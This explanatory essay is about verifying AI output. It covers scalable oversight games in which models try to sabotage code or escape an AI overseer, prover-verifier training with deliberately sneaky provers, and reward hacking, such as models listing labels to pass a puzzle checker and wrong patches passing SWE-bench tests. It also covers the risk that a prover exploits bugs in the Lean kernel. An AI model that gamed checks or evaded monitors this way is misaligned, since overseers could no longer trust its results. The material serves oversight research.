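Weaver did less well on a harder set of mathematics problems where correct answers were rare, as expected from the selection arithmetic. It also needs a lot of computation, using 35.35 exaFLOPs, or about 35 billion billion arithmetic operations, for one question. The researchers then trained a single small model to imitate Weaver's scores, which cut the computation to 1.01 exaFLOPs and kept 98% of the accuracy. That saving makes the method practical for a particular kind of question, though the small model can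 be no more trustworthy than the scores it learned from.

The method assumes that verifiers err independently, and this is its weak point. Two judges that share all their mistakes always agree, so they would look perfect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models, acting as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Weak judges and strong opponents

An overseer may have to check a system that is trying to get past the check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned this into games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" and had language models of different strengths play both sides. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

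$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, and extended the lines to estimate what happens when the system under oversight is 400 general points stronger than the overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
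|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | notice hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The apparently good result for debate is close to no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates. The estimates already account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the checker for the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time will all work only 73% of the time.

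The numbers are rough, because votes on a website are a poor measure of intelligence and the models acted as adversaries only because a prompt told them to. How the ratings changed with ability is more informative. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved more as saboteurs than as inspectors, mainly because more of their sabotage worked. Their successful sabotage was no more likely to escape notice than that of weaker models. In debates on a test of common misconceptions, stronger judges were right more often, but stronger debaters were no better at winning.

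Other experiments with model judges have had mixed results. The theorems about debate assume a judge that follows its rules exactly, which a language model doesn't do. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, but debate had only a limited advantage over judging alone. They suspected this was because nobody had trained the debaters to debate. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and found that judges became more accurate, while the same training for consultants didn't help. A 2026 experiment described earlier found that debate corrected the judgements of people but not those of weaker AI models, so results with model judges may understate how much debate helps human judges.

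### Training the prover and verifier together

In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier learns from a prover that is learning to convince it. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 with small models. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied them to language models, mainly to make the models' solutions easier for people to follow. They used a helpful prover, which tried to get correct solutions accepted, and a sneaky prover, which tried to get wrong ones accepted. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

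In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions, which in theory extends the problems it can check from NP to PSPACE. They proved that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and tries to minimise its errors on the worst possible input. Ordinary training reduces the average error instead, so a verifier with a low average error can still fail every time on a particular input.

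The main experiment used short Python programs. GPT-4o-mini planted a bug in half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, the prover, then discussed each program with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, which had to decide whether the program met its description. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. They were also less likely to get the same program wrong ten times out of ten, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring the worst case.

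Some of this advantage may have come from a weak baseline. The lone verifier had come to reject too many programs, and its accuracy rose a great deal when Hammond and Adam-Day corrected the training method. They warn that their method does not guarantee safety and that it involves training powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

### Checking unfinished work

A verifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can save far more effort than one that checks only the finished text. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyse a *process verifier*, which decides whether the text so far can still be completed into an acceptable answer.

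Suppose a model writes random strings of 20 binary digits, and only the string of 20 zeros is acceptable. If the verifier judges only complete strings, the model needs about a million attempts on average, or 21 million digits. If a process verifier judges each digit as it appears, the model needs an average of two attempts per digit, or 40 digits in all. For strings of length D, the expected number of digits generated falls from $D \cdot 2^D$ to 2D.

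They also proved that a generation task can be NP-hard even when checking a finished answer is easy and the model could in principle write any answer. Their example is choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. A perfect process verifier makes this task easy, because the model can go through the numbers in order and ask the verifier whether the target can still be reached if each one is included or left out. For 100 numbers, this takes at most 200 questions.

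The theorem shows how valuable such a process verifier would be, but not that anyone can build one. To decide whether the target is still within reach, the verifier has to solve the same problem for the remaining numbers. It therefore does the hard computation itself, much as a fast algorithm for deciding whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable would let us find a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. An efficient check of a finished answer doesn't determine whether a partial answer can be completed.

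A trained process verifier is only an approximation, and its errors add up. If it had a 99% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others, it would have less than a 1% chance of judging every step of a 500-step argument correctly. One remedy is to let the model writing the text *backtrack*, erasing its last few words when the verifier rejects them. Botta and colleagues found that this made a language model more accurate and efficient at writing tests for Python functions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how such verifiers err, backtracking can keep the errors from adding up as the text gets longer.

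### Does AI master what is easy to check?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Such a task has five properties: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the answer's quality, and checks can rank answers instead of just passing or failing them. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued that AI can "practice" tasks of this kind.

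Wei thinks checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that can be described in one sentence might take years to test. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. Once someone has written an answer key or a good set of software tests, a computer can check any number of attempts.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit Wei's prediction well. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, their proofs were in a form a computer can check, which gives a quick and nearly noiseless test of success. Factoring fits less well, since the answers are easy to check but AI has found no practical way to find them for large numbers. This isn't a counterexample, because the prediction covers only solvable tasks. But that restriction makes the prediction hard to refute,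 since whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, one can say the task may not be solvable. Factoring also lacks Wei's fifth property, since a wrong guess gives little sign of how close it was.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular. If almost all benchmarks are easy to check, almost all solved benchmarks will be too, whether or not this helped AI solve them.

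Training experiments test the claim more directly and support a weaker version of it. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model they trained, while those at or below 81% made it worse. So a noisy check can harm training, but the benefit isn't proportional to accuracy. One checker told right answers from wrong far better than a standard rule-based one, yet using it as the reward raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

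Models may also learn to pass a check without learning to do the task. Helff and colleagues trained models on puzzles that asked for a general rule to explain a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels. One model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Wrong answers can pass software tests too. In 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems, Rajan's automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed every test.

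## What is left for people when a machine checks the proof?

An incorrect software fix can pass its tests because they try only some of the possible inputs. A proof can cover every input, and AI models now write proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is the closest thing in regular use to an efficient verifier of AI output, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

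### What the kernel checks

In a formal proof, every step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. David Hilbert defined proof along these lines about a century ago, but mathematicians still leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has tried to submit a paper written strictly in Hilbert's system. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that decides whether to accept a proof, needs every step.

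Lean treats a theorem of the form "if A, then B" as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose f is the theorem that any product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is composite, and h is a proof that 8051 is such a product. The kernel accepts f(h) as a proof that 8051 is composite, because h proves what f requires. If someone offers f(h) as a proof that 8053 is composite, the kernel rejects it because f(h) is a proof about 8051. People and AI models usually write short commands, and other parts of Lean use these to build the full proof that the kernel checks.

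Checking time usually grows roughly in proportion to the length of the full proof, but some steps require the kernel to do a calculation. It can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8051 by multiplying, but a one-line proof could also require it to run a program for a billion steps.

By the strict definition, Lean isn't an efficient verifier, because its running time isn't limited by the length of the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, fits on one line, but Anthropic's Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. No algorithm can compute from the length of a provable statement how long its proof might have to be, just as none can compute from the length of a halting program how long its transcript might be.

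In practice, computers can handle proofs of this size. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem by hand, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines on his own machine, but succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

The length also depends on how the proof is written. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines. A rewritten version five days after the first proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many.

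### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is software, and a single bug could make it accept a false theorem, from which any other statement follows. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running every important proof through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

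This protection can fail. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and that an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too. AI judges that share blind spots also miss the same errors.

Breitner's answer is a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of correctness. When volunteers tested the Riemann hypothesis proof, several independent checkers accepted it, including two with such a proof. But a proof about a checker has its own assumptions, such as the consistency of Lean's logic. DeMillo and Lipton also cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a flaw that is absent from the source code of the program it compiles.

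People therefore still have to trust a few programs, but anyone can rerun those programs and try to break them. They don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, unless it finds and exploits a bug in one of the programs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. If a model ever found such an exploit, training that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce it, so a bug matters more when the prover has millions of attempts.

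### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall a,b,c,n\in\mathbb N,\quad n\ge 3\;\to\; a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers $\mathbb N$ include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. This kind of mistake makes a proof impossible, but other mistakes make a statement too easy, so a model can prove it without addressing the real problem.

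*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions that people often treat as one when they say a machine has verified a result.

| Layer | Question | Who answers it | Cost as the number of claims grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the proof establish the formal statement? | the kernel | falls towards zero |
| Fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what people intended? | an expert who also reads Lean | about the same for each claim |
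| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | the research community | rises |

They measured the first two layers in ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, so people had to read only about one byte for every 379 that the kernel checked. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for the purpose, although many experts have examined the definitions in Lean's library, Mathlib. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, had 40 definitions, including its own versions of a Turing machine and the class NP.

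At ten minutes each, comparing all 218 definitions with their usual meanings would take about 36 hours. That is little time for ten major results, but the work needs specialists in several fields who can also read Lean. OpenAI's records list the review as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human specialist had done it.

One of the ten results led to a dispute. Alain Connes had conjectured that any group with two special properties can be recovered from a certain algebra built from it. OpenAI's model produced a counterexample, and within a day a critic claimed that the groups it used lacked one of the properties. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the criticism, others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, and some people asked language models who was right. Four weeks later, the dispute was still unresolved.

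A specialist could probably have settled most of the dispute by reading the 223 lines of the formal statement. The critic objected that some lemmas didn't apply to the groups in question, but Kallel and El Louadi report that the statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups have the property, and the critic could be right only if a definition or the checker was faulty. Kallel and El Louadi still think the objection means that an auditor would have to follow the proof as well as the statement, which seems mistaken.

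*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that another researcher, Zhou, has since independently found a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, with some help from an AI model. The conjecture is therefore false, but Zhou's counterexample is one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed mathematical error across 18 assessments of the ten results, but some assessments left difficult steps unchecked. One reviewer appeared to have found an error, but software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from a PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

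### Can a machine judge the statement?

A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if someone first writes the question in formal terms, and that new version may not match the original question either. Kallel and El Louadi take this argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988, and conclude that a person has to make the final judgement.

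A trained model can still produce a judgment, but so far an unreliable one. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of formal statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one version and rejected the other. Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of the pairs. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but the model had scored them 10 and 2.

People don't have to repeat the final judgement for every proof of the same statement. Once experts have agreed on a formal statement, a program can confirm that any number of later proofs establish exactly that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, which predates Alpöge's proof. Two tools confirmed that he had proved that statement, and the day after the release, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified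 both the statement and the proof.

Even the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean needed care. Lean assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. If this arbitrary value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes 1.

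Where possible, an overseer should settle the statement to be proved before an AI system starts work, so that the system can't tailor it. This is harder in new subjects. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in the list of groups would have made the theorem false.

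### How people checked the ETH refutation

OpenAI had a Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, but it wanted people to understand the result. It asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside group, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that they received no pay and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. The group also plans to write a fully readable proof and hold review meetings online in 2026 and in person in 2027.

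Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker running-time bound than the paper gives. The weaker bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone using the paper's bound has to rely on the written argument.

Anthropic's paper on its refutation states that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it, according to passages quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. This weakens the evidence that the printed paper and the Lean code describe the same argument, because copies of a model may misread a definition in the same way, but it doesn't affect the kernel's check of the formal statement. Mazor and Pass's elementary refutation gives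 people a much shorter argument to read.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The company had consulted an independent advisory group on how to publish them, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Its models took an average of three hours per result. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all.

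Lean can remove part of this burden, but only for results it has checked. According to Buzzard's post, 290 theorems in the release came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem. It withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

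*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises four tests that Buzzard proposes for AI-written proofs. The formal statement must match the intended one, the code must compile, the code must prove exactly that formal statement, and an independent checker must accept the proof. The first test needs someone who understands the mathematics, while the other three need computers and some technical skill. In mid-November, nobody had yet run all four tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

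### DeMillo and Lipton's case against automated proof

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read it, criticise it, teach it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now describe OpenAI's release as "industrial pollution". They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort but human attention is still limited, and that a company has no right to make mathematicians sort through hundreds of manuscripts. They challenge AI developers to choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

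They also doubt that formal definitions can capture what mathematicians mean. Leonhard Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it gives 4. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians needed another century to find a suitable definition.

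The example also supports formal checking. If Euler's definition had allowed picture frames, a sound kernel would have rejected every attempted proof, and he would have had to look for the missing condition. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics independently, had a similar experience with a 60-page manuscript about magic squares. A journal's reviewer gave the manuscript very little attention and suggested formalising the argument in Lean instead of looking for an error. Formalising it forced Fukui to write down a claim that the manuscript needed but had never proved.

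DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will never finish checking truly interesting theorems, because people will keep revising the definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are strong evidence against this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its reliability, which formal checking can increase. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, was so long that its referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. People then spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof, which settled the matter.

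Their better argument is that a verdict from Lean conveys one bit of information, whereas a good proof gives people methods they can use elsewhere. Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a paper because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics behind his own proof. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

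Supporters of formal proof accept much of this. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favour a large formalisation effort but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage. Fukui argues that the social process has shifted to agreeing on the statement before the proof arrives and working out afterwards why the statement is true.

### Who judges the specification of a program?

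When a proof is about software, an overseer may want only the yes-or-no answer that DeMillo and Lipton dismiss. Nobody needs new insight from a proof that a compression program never loses data, for example.

In early 2026, a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the model then proved it correct "for every possible input", as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, puts it. The theorem is slightly narrower, because it covers only data smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes, about a gigabyte. For such data, decompressing the compressed data returns the original at every compression level.

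A compression program that returned the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, because it would lose nothing. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller, the program to finish quickly, or other programs to be able to read its files. Users have to rely on tests for these properties or add them to the *specification*, the exact statement of what a correct program must do.

If training rewarded any program with an accepted proof, copying the input would be the easiest way to earn the reward. Letting the model also write the specification would make this worse, since it could choose one that is easy to satisfy.

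Some omissions are hard to notice. A proof that an encryption program always produces the correct output doesn't show that the program keeps the key secret, because its running time may vary with the key. To notice this, a reviewer has to know that attackers measure running times. Kallel and El Louadi expect reviewing specifications to become the main limit on verified AI-written code, and recommend assigning it to a named person with time set aside. They also want developers to disclose who reviewed each formal statement and which definitions come from outside a trusted library.

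Compression is a favourable case because its central requirement fits in one line and everyone agrees on it. *VeriBase* (2026) aims to make proofs about software easier by building libraries of theorems automatically, but better proof tools don't show whether a specification includes everything its users need.

People can reuse a specification. Once engineers have agreed on one for compression, they can accept a hundred AI-written versions of the program without reading any of the code, provided each comes with a checked proof. Reuse saves less work when the requirements change with every release, because someone has to review the specification again each time. Nobody has a specification that would let Lean check whether a contract clause is fair to both parties.
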